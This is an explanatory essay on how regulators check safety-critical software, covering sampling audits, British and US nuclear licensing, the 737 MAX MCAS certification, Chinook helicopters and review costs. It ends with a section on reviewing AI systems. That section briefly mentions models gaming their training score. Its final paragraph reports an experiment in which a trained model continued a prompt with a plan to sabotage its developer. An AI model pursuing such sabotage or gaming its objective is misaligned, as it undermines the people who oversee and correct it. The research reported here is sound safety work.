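An auditor would have to check 51 of 200 modules to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty module if ten were faulty. If only one were faulty, the auditor would have to check 190, which is close to a line-by-line review.

So checking a slice is a good way to tell a careful developer from a careless one, though a poor way to find an isolated flaw. If a careless process leaves 40 faulty modules in 200 and a careful one leaves two, the careless developer passes the audit less than 1% of the time and the careful one 81% of the time. A regulator who initially thought the two equally likely can be about 99% sure after a clean slice that the process was careful. But the careful developer's two faulty modules are still in the program, and either one alone might prevent a shutdown.

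These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault in the modules examined. If the auditor notices only four in five of the faulty modules examined, the chance of catching at least one of ten faulty modules falls from 66% to 57%. The figures also assume that the modules are chosen at random, but a slice is a connected set of modules that somebody picked. If faults cluster in one function, a slice through another function will miss them.

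Regulators usually check the newest or riskiest parts instead of a random sample. A clean result therefore can't be used to estimate what percentage of the whole program would pass. A regulator could do both, checking the parts of greatest concern and a separate random sample.

A faulty module in the slice is also evidence about the modules outside it. Finding one faulty module in 20 suggests there are about ten in 200, although the true number could easily be three or 30. The developer should therefore correct the module and also find out how the fault got past its own checks and where else the same thing could have happened.

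### Britain's two-part rule

For the most critical software, British regulators require more than a good process and a checked sample. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, sets out a two-part rule: production excellence and independent confidence building. The rule applies to almost any safety system that depends on software, because the threshold is a claimed probability of failure on demand of about 3 in 10.

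Production excellence means the developer built the system well. The evidence includes compliance with current design standards, a quality management system, and a test programme that covers every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it before installation, and the operator should then show that it works with the plant.

Developers often have gaps in this evidence, especially if they did not design the product for nuclear use. The operator may fill a gap with what the guide calls a compensating activity, which targets that particular weakness. For instance, if the manufacturer never analysed its code, the operator could commission a static analysis.

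Independent confidence building is an examination of the finished product by people who did not supply it. They look for faults in the final software, check how the developer designed and produced it, and assess the whole test programme. They should usually use different methods from the developer's, because two teams using the same tool may overlook the same fault.

Under the guide, operators also can't count the same evidence twice. If an operator has used static analysis to fill a gap in production excellence, the same analysis can't also serve as an independent measure, though a second analysis with a different tool may be different enough. If the independent checkers find a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is sound.

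The independent measures for the EPR's protection system were statistical testing, static analysis with MALPAS, and a check that the compiler had translated the code correctly. ONR accepted less checking where the claim was weaker. The core units, which decide when to trip the reactor, had a claimed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and EDF and AREVA agreed to compare all their source code with the installed machine code. The interface units, through which operators send permissions and resets, had a claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. For these units, the companies relied on tests and an independent review of the compiler, and ONR told the future operator to investigate whether the full comparison was practicable.

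A feasibility study found that the main method, compliance analysis with MALPAS, could not be carried out on one module, the code that configures the system for a particular plant. The companies proposed to work backwards from that code to the functions it performs, and to check its integrity separately. A regulator would do well to ask for a list of such exceptions, because companies that say they analysed the software can easily mean only the parts that the tool could handle.

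Less demanding claims can be supported by more modest evidence. Guerra and Sheridan (2014), in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification*, describe what British practice typically expects of a device that may fail on 1 demand in 10 or 1 in 100. Good commercial practice and a recognised quality standard may support production excellence. The independent measures might be commissioning tests, a record of previous use, and evidence of the manufacturer's pedigree.

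Guerra and Sheridan, who assess such devices at Adelard, argue that process evidence is not enough even at this level, but process still matters. They compare an old instrument whose paperwork has been lost with one whose manufacturer worked haphazardly. Both may lack the same documents. Tests and years of field experience may make up for the old instrument's lost paperwork. But the haphazard manufacturer may have kept no control over versions, so nobody can tell whether the good test results apply to the version on sale.

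The weak point of the British rule is the judgement that connects its two parts. If the case on one part is stronger, ONR expects less of the other, as long as both are sound, but it has no formula for how much less. For the most critical systems, it expects another independent person to judge whether the chosen measures are adequate together, and that person also has to rely on experience.

### The 2026 common position

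ONR belongs to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries, including Canada, China, Germany and South Korea. The task force's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out what the members agree an operator has to show. They regard it as widely accepted that a safety assessment of software cannot be limited to verifying and testing the finished code.

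The members ask for evidence on the quality of the development process, the adequacy of the product, and the competence of the staff. The operator and the regulator should agree at the start of the project on which evidence will support which claim and when it will be ready. Such an agreement would have helped at Darlington, where the developers complained that the standard kept changing. The operator also has to take account of evidence against its claims, such as failed tests.

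An independent assessment must cover the final version of the software as well as the process used to produce it. The assessors must be competent, organisationally separate from the supplier, and uninvolved in developing or buying the system. They decide how widely and deeply to look. The task force recognises that this independence can leave assessors without the information and familiarity with the system that they need to examine it well.

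The task force is cautious about relying on third-party certificates. A certificate can be useful, but it covers a particular version, function and environment, and does not show that the device is safe in a particular plant. The operator and the regulator must have access to the detailed report behind it. The operator must also understand that report well enough to reach its own view, so it can't use the certificate in place of competent staff.

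The task force counts a record of trouble-free use as the same sort of evidence as a test of the integrated system, but not as proof of good design. The earlier installations must have used the same functions with the same range of inputs. The task force also forbids operators from using four systems that each fail on 1 demand in 10 in place of a single system that meets a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The four would together fail on only 1 demand in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but combining them this way would make weak evidence look strong.

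A common position is weaker than a law. The members write "shall" only where they are unanimous, but national rules may differ, and the members accept that another practice may occasionally suffice. They say the positions still apply to artificial intelligence in nuclear plants, though many of the requirements depend on having a written specification to check the software against.

### When US practice lets testing stand alone

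Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff take part in the task force's meetings, although the NRC is not a member. The NRC has published the 2022 edition as a technical reference for its future guidance. Its rules concentrate on the narrower question of whether an operator must plan for the same software fault disabling several channels at once.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, describes three ways to rule out a software common cause failure under the NRC staff's 2021 position: diversity within the system, testing, and defensive measures in the design. The list comes from its *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft it submitted for discussion. Its August 2020 version had described the testing route as extensive testing that suits only simple devices.

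The restriction follows from the NRC staff's definition of testing, which requires checking every output for every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 combinations. If its response depends on the last three combinations it received, there are about 1.07 billion sequences. Testing them all takes 12 days at a thousand tests a second, or 34 years at one a second. A slightly larger device, or one whose response depends on more of its past inputs, would take too long to test this way.

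For a simple device, though, testing every input gives very strong evidence. The tester doesn't need an operational profile or any assumptions about the code. The result is comparable to a mathematical proof, except that it also covers the compiler and the hardware the tests ran on. It won't help if the required outputs are wrong.

The institute wanted a practical version of the third route for larger systems. It proposed that developers meet design objectives drawn from an international standard and argue that they had met them in an assurance case, which is much like a safety case. Its main evidence was a review by the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. The review covered more than 1.6 billion operating hours for platforms built to the standard and found no software fault that had disabled several channels together.

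That record is decent evidence that the standard produces stable platforms, but weak evidence about a new trip function. Under the usual formula, it would give 95% confidence in a rate below about two such failures per billion hours. But the hours come from several platforms in many applications, and a protection system spends most of its hours waiting for a demand. The institute also extends the result from the platform, which many plants share, to the application software, which engineers write for one plant. The task force would count those hours only if the functions and inputs were the same.

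In 2023 the NRC's commissioners widened the options again by allowing operators to use risk analysis to justify how much diversity a plant needs. This may direct effort to the systems that matter most, but somebody still has to estimate the probability of a shared fault.

### Moving checks from the licence to later inspections

The NRC has also changed when it checks. Under the older procedure for a major digital upgrade, an operator sent in documents as the project advanced, and the staff waited for the detailed design and much of the test evidence before approving a change to the licence. In December 2018, the NRC revised its licensing guidance to add an alternative, in which the staff can decide based on the system's architecture, its requirements, the planned development process and the operator's plan for overseeing its supplier. NRC inspectors look at the detailed design, the coding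 and the factory tests after that decision.

Waterford 3, a reactor in Louisiana, was the first to complete the new route when it received approval in 2021 to replace the computers that calculate how close the core is to its limits.

Early review appeals to operators because they learn whether the regulator accepts the concept before they pay for all of the work. It also catches architectural mistakes, such as the EPR's two-way connections, while they are cheap to correct. Inspectors who visit a factory can see things that a licence reviewer working from documents cannot.

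However, a regulator that defers checks gives up some of its leverage. A reviewer can withhold approval until an answer is satisfactory, but an inspector who finds the same problem after the licence decision has to require a correction from a company that may already have scheduled an outage to install the equipment. The NRC can still do that, but some of the pressure has moved from the company to the NRC. ONR also defers many checks, but it tied the EPR's independent software checks to a fixed point before the reactor raises power. A regulator that defers checks needs a point like this, at which unfinished work automatically stops the project.

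### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In aviation, the regulator relies much more on the developer's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of a manufacturer make findings on its behalf. It has delegated such work in some form for decades, partly because it could never employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. When the 737 MAX was being certified, Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of some 45 people oversaw it.

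The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At steep angles to the oncoming air, this made the nose rise more easily than the rules allow. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a steep angle and a strong g-force, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed similar handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. It removed the g-force condition and, because the tail has less effect at low speed, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and two uncorrected movements were enough to use up almost all of the tail's travel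 in that direction, which is a little under 5 degrees.

MCAS now depended on a single sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle of the airflow. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", the category for failures that add to the crew's workload without causing serious harm. The rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Catastrophic failures must be far rarer, and the design must not allow a single fault to cause one. The "major" rating therefore made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor, and gave the FAA less reason to spend its limited time on the system.

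The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise the movement within seconds and counter it with the usual controls. In a simulator session in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, and that none of them had reported it to the agency.

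The FAA at first kept approval of the relevant safety assessment for itself but later delegated it. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change to MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the low-speed version because they had flown with it. But key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not known. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS.

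So the agency had the information in a sense, but the offices that needed it did not. An engineer who saw only the documents would have thought the function had a quarter of its real power and hardly ever operated.

### The combination nobody tested

Boeing tested unintended MCAS movements in a simulator. According to a September 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, it simulated the movement of the tail but not the faults that could cause it. A failed vane can trigger MCAS and also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The simulator pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve, while a real crew would have several at once, most of which would draw their attention away from the tail movement.

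This is a common gap between a safety assessment and a test. Engineers analyse the effect of each failure in turn, so it is natural to test each effect by itself. A tester who had fed a false angle into a simulation of the complete aircraft would have seen all the effects together, even without knowing about MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a wrongly calibrated vane. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous day, and survived after cutting the power to the motor that moves the tail. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. That crew had been told about MCAS and did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back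 by hand.

### The 2019 international review

The FAA asked a group from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents Boeing sent to the FAA did not present MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The information was fragmented, and nobody outside the company could easily follow the function from its purpose to its effects.

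The reviewers concluded that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS, and wasn't involved enough, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposals were adequate. They believed that with full knowledge the agency would probably have examined MCAS more closely, because it used the tail in a way earlier designs had not. They also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, which they thought might come from conflicting priorities.

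A committee appointed by the transportation secretary also defended delegation, reporting in January 2020 that the system was sound and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not have made it safer. The committee had grounds for this view, since US airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system and Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions followed accepted industry practice. FAA engineers might have accepted that assumption too.

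But this defence applies better to the assumption about pilots than to the rest. An FAA engineer who had checked a slice of MCAS, from the stated limit of 0.6 degrees to the flight software, would have found 2.5 degrees in the code without any special insight into pilots. Both conditions that justified checking a slice at Darlington were missing, since the delegates were under pressure and the agency had no routine check that a developer could not foresee.

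A random sample of the thousands of functions in an airliner would probably have missed MCAS, so reviewers would have had to choose deliberately what to check. A sensible rule is to look first at functions that changed late, use old equipment for a new purpose, or can move the controls without pilot input, all of which were true of MCAS.

### Delegation since 2020

The FAA itself approved the redesign before clearing the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares readings from both vanes, acts only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

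Congress changed the system the following month in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. If a system can move the controls without the pilots, they must explain how it works and how it may fail. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and give them an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. The FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has itself checked the assumptions about human behaviour.

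These measures directly address the failures over MCAS, but the delegates still work for the manufacturer, so the conflict of interest remains. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly over pay and the ranking of employees for layoffs.

A month before that report, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Better checking of the design would not have prevented this production fault, but the NTSB found in 2025 that the FAA's surveillance and audits of Boeing had been ineffective. Inspectors had records of repeated problems with the same kind of factory work and had not acted on the pattern.

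By then the FAA had taken back some of the delegated work. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that authority, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. It had also renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years from June 2025. Alternating weeks is a reasonable experiment because the agency can compare the defects its own inspectors find with those Boeing's find on the same production line. The comparison would be fairer if Boeing didn't know in advance whose week it was.

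### Reactors that another department has tested

The latest US experiment in relying on other people's work began with an executive order of 23 May 2025, which directed the NRC to set up a faster approval route for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested and shown to work safely. The NRC's review should cover only the risks that arise from the new use, not those the departments have already dealt with. The order allowed nine months for proposed rules and 18 for final ones, so the final rules are due in November 2026.

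The NRC has since given its staff a way to take part earlier. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) reports that guidance released in January 2026 allows staff to observe the departments' safety reviews, ask questions and submit input. On 25 March, the commission also adopted Part 53, a broader licensing rule that Nuclear Engineering International (2026) describes as the first new licensing framework for reactors since 1989. The rule covers any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analysis to work out their safety requirements, whether or not a department has tested the design.

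The simplest argument for the faster route is that two agencies should not pay specialists to check the same calculation. The Energy Department's laboratories have run experimental reactors since the 1940s and know some designs better than the NRC does. A working reactor also provides evidence that a design review cannot. In April 1986 engineers in Idaho switched off the coolant pumps of an experimental reactor called EBR-II at full power, with its automatic shutdown disabled. The reactor shut itself down as the core heated up and expanded. Later the same day they cut off the system that removed its heat, and it shut itself down again. A regulator with these results has much less reason to doubt the designers' model of the physics.

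A test reactor can't, however, show that serious accidents are rare. The NRC's benchmark for severe core damage is about once in 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. Showing that by experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. One reactor running for a year without an accident shows only that the rate is below three a year, at the same confidence. The claim that accidents are rare therefore has to rest on analysis, and the NRC needs to know who did the analysis and how carefully anyone checked it.

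The commercial reactor may also differ from the one the department tested. It may be larger, run for decades instead of months, stand near a town, and have operators who did not help design it. The order lets the NRC examine risks that come from the new use, so the scope of its review depends largely on how broadly it interprets that phrase. The commission could treat a new pump supplier as a detail the department has already covered, or as a new source of failures.

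Critics also point to the departments' interests. The Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional work when Congress split that agency in the 1970s, and a companion order gave it the goal of bringing at least three new test reactors to a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026. That deadline puts the department under some of the same pressure as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, though it has no share price to protect and its staff do not work for the reactor's designer.

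How well the route works will probably depend on the access NRC staff get during the department's review. An observer who can read the calculations, choose a sample the designer did not expect and record unanswered questions gives the commission grounds for accepting the result later. The guidance lets NRC staff ask questions, but the department decides whether a test reactor can start. If a question is still open then, the NRC should be able to take it up again when the designer applies for a commercial licence, even if the department considers the risk already addressed.

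## What each method costs

Certifying a reactor design takes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff about 180,000 hours on average. In the six certifications for which the agency gives figures, the total ranged from 108,000 to 257,000 hours. At its 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the applicant's bill would be between $34 million and $82 million. The hours required help explain why the White House wants the staff to accept other departments' work.

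### The regulator's hours and the developer's

An applicant usually spends far more on its own work than on the regulator's fees. NuScale, an American company that applied at the end of 2016 to certify a small reactor, said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million labour hours on the information for its application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. The company expected to pay $55 million to $65 million for the review, according to April 2018 slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NuScale had also paid $12 million for eight years of discussions before applying. Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators* reports that those discussions took 43,000 hours of NRC staff time.

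NuScale spent about seven dollars on preparation for every dollar of expected fees. This ratio overstates the burden of review, because the company would have needed much of the same engineering to build the reactor.

NuScale's application ran to over 12,000 pages, and the company made another 2 million pages available for NRC audits. To read all of it in 180,000 hours, staff would have to read 11 pages an hour and do nothing else. Even a full design review therefore relies partly on checking a sample.

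The NRC received the application on 6 January 2017, according to its *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020. It certified the design in January 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. About 40% of the six years passed after the staff had completed their main technical work, so a shallower review would not have shortened that part. In its account of the lessons, the NRC says that it and the applicant resolved the hardest issues sooner by listing them and concentrating on them.

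Britain's review of the EPR took a similar amount of work. Hibbert reports in *Fully energised about nuclear safety* that the regulators' assessment of the EPR and the Westinghouse AP1000 took about 50,000 working days and over £50 million in its first four years. If the work was split equally between the two designs, each needed about 190,000 hours, close to the American average. The EPR still had 31 open issues at that point, and its assessment continued until the end of 2012, so the final total was higher.

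| Design | Regulator's review | Developer's preparation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale | $55 million to $65 million expected, plus $12 million before the application | Over $500 million and 2 million hours | 3 years 8 months to the safety evaluation, 6 years to certification |
| UK EPR | Roughly £25 million and 25,000 working days in the first four years, if the two designs shared the work equally | No comparable figure | Over 5 years |

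### Seven thousand changes at Hinkley Point C

A review also costs money when it leads the developer to change the design. In January 2024 the EDF company building Hinkley Point C announced further cost increases and delays. It said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. After journalists began to name the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as the sole cause of the increases and delays, it published *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (ONR, 2024), which examines its own role.

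ONR could not identify the 7,000 changes individually. It believes about 5,000 date from the basic design work of 2014 to 2018, and 2,000 from the start of detailed design in 2019. The company rated only 7% of the later group as significant, and some of those greatly affected cost or schedule but had no safety purpose. The regulators had agreed only 82 changes during the original assessment, some of which came from experience at other EPRs. ONR estimates the building changes resulting from the assessment added less than 5% to the steel and concrete in the main civil works.

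Comparing 82 with 7,000 is misleading, though, because one early change can cause hundreds of later ones. The hard-wired backup for the reactor's protection computers, for example, needed more space and cooling. When the company later redesigned the ventilation, partly to allow for such changes, it added a floor to each of two buildings. ONR puts the extra concrete for those buildings at under 2% of the total, but admits that redesigning them and everything inside took considerable effort.

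ONR concluded that the changes it examined were proportionate. This is convincing for the backup system, because the Finnish and French regulators had raised the same objection to the original design, and Finland's EPR also has a hard-wired backup. ONR adds that this backup cannot be hacked, a benefit that has grown since 2012.

The wider conclusion is harder to accept on ONR's word, because the regulator was judging its own work and had no cost figures for at least one major change, the replacement of fibrous insulation with metal. ONR accepts that the changes took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated. It also points out that the companies never argued that any change was grossly disproportionate, though British law allowed them to. But an applicant waiting for approval may find it cheaper to comply than to argue for months, so the lack of objections is only weak evidence that the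 changes were worth their cost.

### Darlington's delay

At Darlington, the delay probably cost much more than the review. Craigen and colleagues put the total cost of the shutdown computers, including hardware, at about C$16 million, of which about C$4 million went on verification. Kelly gives a figure of more than $18 million for verification alone, though the two estimates may count different work. Software problems delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and perhaps by as much as a year. At C$20 million a month in interest, a delay of two or three months would have cost C$40 million to C$60 million, and a year would have cost C$240 million.

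It is uncertain how much of the delay the software caused. Parnas noted that vibration and faulty bearings also held up the station, though he was sure the shutdown system would have remained an obstacle without the mathematical check. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save it C$1 million. It considered going back to conventional hardware, but the parts would have taken a year to arrive.

The regulator put much less effort into the verification than Ontario Hydro and AECL, which had up to 30 people on it at once. It had far fewer staff than the companies and normally audited only their processes, so it brought in Parnas and Taylor from outside. Once the work was delaying the licence, Glenn Archinoff, who led the comparison of the tables, could choose from Ontario Hydro's best staff, and other projects presumably had to do without the people he chose.

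Wassyng and colleagues argue that verification after development is much harder than it needs to be. In the redesign, checking the design before the code made each comparison smaller and let the engineers find mistakes before building on them.

The timing of the objections also mattered. In October 1985 the regulator complained that programmers had begun coding before the company issued a specification. To fix that, the company would probably have had to write the specification and change any code that disagreed with it. By January 1989, a major change to the code would have caused a major delay to a power station that was almost ready to run.

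Parnas blamed the structure of the code for the high cost of verification at Darlington, but Ontario Hydro, AECL and Leveson disagreed. Craigen and colleagues attribute most of the cost to doing the proofs by hand and learning a new method. A second project with better tools would avoid much of that cost, whatever the structure of its code. Both explanations suggest that Darlington is a poor guide to what a review costs when the developer has planned for it from the start.

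### The helicopters that could not fly in cloud

Britain's Ministry of Defence ran into trouble with eight Chinook helicopters because it had no right to examine their software. In July 1995 it decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should be an enhanced version, the Mk 3, with longer range and better night vision and navigation. The planned cost of the eight was £259 million (National Audit Office, 2004). The new displays didn't fit the existing cockpit, and the ministry could not afford the fully digital one that the Dutch air force had bought, so it settled for a mixture of the two.

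The contractor had delivered all eight Chinook Mk 3s by December 2001, and they met or exceeded the contract's requirements. But the contract did not require anyone to analyse the cockpit software's code and documents to British defence standards. The ministry had assumed it could base the safety case on the helicopters' similarity to the Dutch Chinooks. That argument failed because no other Chinook had this mixed cockpit. Without evidence that the flight displays were reliable, the ministry restricted the Mk 3 to flying above 500 feet and clear of cloud, where pilots could navigate by looking outside. The helicopters could therefore be used only for limited trials.

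By 2004, one of the main suppliers of the cockpit electronics had offered access to some software data. The National Audit Office warned that analysing the data would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the software didn't suit the methods used to confirm that its design was robust. A buyer's contract should therefore secure the right to see the code and also require the developer to write and document the software in a way that reviewers can analyse.

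The ministry spent years on a project to make the Mk 3 usable, then abandoned it in 2007 and chose to convert the helicopters to the simpler Mk 2 standard. According to the Ministry of Defence, it signed a $115 million conversion contract with Boeing that December and expected the conversion to increase its Chinook fleet in Afghanistan in 2010. The National Audit Office's 2008 report put the total cost at about £422 million, 63% above the original £259 million. That total excluded further spending on night-flying equipment the helicopters still needed, and they would be less capable than the ministry had wanted.

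The Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) blames the increase on lack of access as well as a badly defined contract, slow decisions and a failure to consult Boeing about the cost of the conversion, the estimate for which rose by 70%. But the committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, said that buying the aircraft without access to the source code had hamstrung the programme from the start.

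The ministry would have had to pay for access in 1995 too, but it could still have bargained or bought a different cockpit. By 2001 it owned eight helicopters, and the contractor had done what the contract required. A regulator is in a similar position if it asks for design records only after the developer has signed its supply contracts. It can still refuse approval, but it may have no legal way to make a supplier hand over the code.

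### Repeating the tests or repeating the review

Testing has large fixed costs. The tester needs representative equipment, a simulator of the plant, and an oracle to check the results. Each run after that needs little labour, unless staff process the results by hand, as they did at Darlington.

Much of the running cost comes from repeating tests, including physical ones, after a change. When the builders of Hinkley Point C replaced the fibrous insulation, they had to test pumps again. The new insulation changed the kind of debris the pumps would have to handle after an accident, so the data from the French EPR at Flamanville no longer applied.

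For a rough comparison with design review, suppose a program has 26,000 lines, about as many as Darlington's, divided into 200 equal modules. Verifying Darlington's software took 35 person-years, or about 7,700 working days. At that rate, reviewing one 130-line module would take about 39 working days. If an engineer changes one module after the program has passed 50,000 one-minute tests, the regulator might ask for any of the following.

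| Check after the change | Skilled work | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat all 50,000 tests | Setting up, and investigating any failures | 35 days on one rig |
| Review the changed module | 39 working days | 10 working days for four reviewers |
| Review it and four modules that depend on it | 193 working days | 48 working days for four reviewers |
| Review the whole program again | 7,700 working days | 17 months for 25 reviewers |

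With four reviewers and one rig, review finishes sooner than testing only if the change affects one or two modules. Testing takes fewer hours of skilled labour in every case. But if each test took ten minutes instead of one, reviewing all five modules would be much quicker than testing them.

Darlington's pace is also a pessimistic estimate, because the team was inventing its method as it worked. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the engineers on the redesign avoided some repeated checks by specifying constants as ranges and verifying the software for every value in the range. For instance, if analysts have verified the software for every trip pressure from 75 to 85 bar, an operator can change the setting from 80 to 82 without a new proof. The 50,000 tests at 80 bar provide direct evidence only about the old setting.

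Reviewing only the changed module is cheaper than rerunning every test, but it provides less assurance. It cannot show that the rest of the program is unaffected unless the design isolates the change, and it gives no new measurement of the whole system's failure rate. A sensible compromise is to review each change when an engineer makes it, then run the full set of tests once on the version that will go into service.

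The cost of waiting also depends on whether the plant can run in the meantime. At Darlington's rate of interest, delaying a finished station by 35 days would cost about C$23 million. If the station can safely run on the old version while a separate rig tests the new one, the operator avoids most of that cost.

### Who pays for a missed flaw

The organisation that decides how much checking to do often bears only some of the consequences of a wrong decision. The taxpayer paid for the Mk 3's conversion. British troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters, so they made more journeys by dangerous roads. For special operations they flew Mk 2s with added night-vision equipment, which the Public Accounts Committee says made the aircraft harder to fly. The 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes had no say in how closely the FAA examined MCAS.

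Suppose a review costs C$4 million and delays a power station by three months, and each month of delay costs C$20 million. If a serious accident would cost C$10 billion, the review pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of one over the station's life by at least 0.64 percentage points. If the developer does the same review early enough to avoid any delay, 0.04 points is enough. But if the operator would have to pay only C$1 billion of the damage, the reduction must be ten times as large for the review to pay for itself from the operator's perspective. The operator will then want to stop checking well before the public would, even if both agree on the risks.

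### When a slow review makes people less safe

The Nuclear Energy Institute argued in its 2018 slides that inefficient reviews are "counter to safety" because they hold back better reactors. It said NuScale's design was demonstrably safer than existing plants and had a third as many safety systems, so the review should have cost less. It also complained that NRC staff asked for more information than they needed for reasonable assurance of safety.

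The institute represents the companies that pay the fees. A reactor with fewer safety systems also depends more on each one, so a simpler design may need fewer reviews but equally deep ones. Still, the general argument is sound, and other cases support it. After Darlington, some managers in the Canadian companies put off replacing old hardware with computers, even where they could justify the change technically, because they feared uncontrollable licensing costs. Grounding the Chinooks left soldiers on dangerous roads, although the cause was a lack of access to the software, not a slow reviewer.

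The danger of delay depends on what people use in the meantime and on how long a missed flaw would last. Suppose an old system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident each year. A new one would cut this to 1 in 10,000 if it is sound, but raise it to 1 in 100 if it has a hidden flaw. If the new system is sound, keeping the old one for another year during the review adds 9 in 10,000 to the chance of an accident.

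If the new system will run for 30 years and nobody would otherwise find a flaw in it, a review that is certain to catch the flaw is worth the wait even if the chance of one is only 0.3%. If the operators would notice and correct the flaw within a year anyway, the review is worth the wait only if that chance is at least about 9%. The critics' case is therefore strongest for systems that are much safer than what they replace and whose flaws soon become obvious without causing an accident. It is weakest for protection systems like Darlington's, which may run for decades before a rare emergency reveals a flaw.

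## What can be tested and what can be reviewed in an AI system

The source code that runs a large language model is fairly short, and a reviewer who read every line would learn almost nothing about what the model will write. The code specifies a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers to multiply by, called weights, are set during training, when a program adjusts them in small steps until the model's outputs score well. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, used in several of the experiments below, has about 70 billion weights. Reading them at one a second would take more than 2,000 years, and the reviewer could not match any of them to a requirement.

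In principle, an analyst could still describe a neural network with a function table like those at Darlington. In the simplest networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

For each combination of units that are on and off, the network reduces to a single formula, which would fill one row of the table. A network of ten units needs up to 1,024 rows, and one of 84 units could need 2 × 10²⁵. Large models have millions of units, many of a more complicated kind.

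The analyst would also have nothing to compare the table with, because nobody can write down the right reply to every message the way engineers can state a shutdown system's right response to every pressure. According to *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study commissioned by the British regulator ONR, it is often difficult to specify fully what an AI product should do because its inputs are so complex and diverse.

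### The parts that people wrote or chose

A reviewer can still examine much of an AI system, because people wrote the software around the model and chose what to train it on.

| Part | What a reviewer can check | What the review leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where it came from, what the developer removed, whether it contains examples of dangerous behaviour | What the model learned from it |
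| Training objective | Which outputs earned a high score, and who or what did the scoring | Whether the model found an unintended way to earn the score |
| Training records | How behaviour changed between saved versions, and what went wrong along the way | Changes that nobody measured |
| Software around the model | Filters, permissions, logs and monitoring, line by line if necessary | The behaviour of any filter that is itself an AI model |
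| Model internals | Signs of particular concepts in the model's calculations | Most of what the calculations do |

Reviewers can miss problems when they read a model's training data. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned from the work of another model that had instructions to subtly sabotage the company. The researchers removed the instructions and the private reasoning from the data before training. When they later gave the trained model the opening words of a sentence about its next deployment, it continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. The researchers suggest it may have picked up the goal from examples that did not state it.

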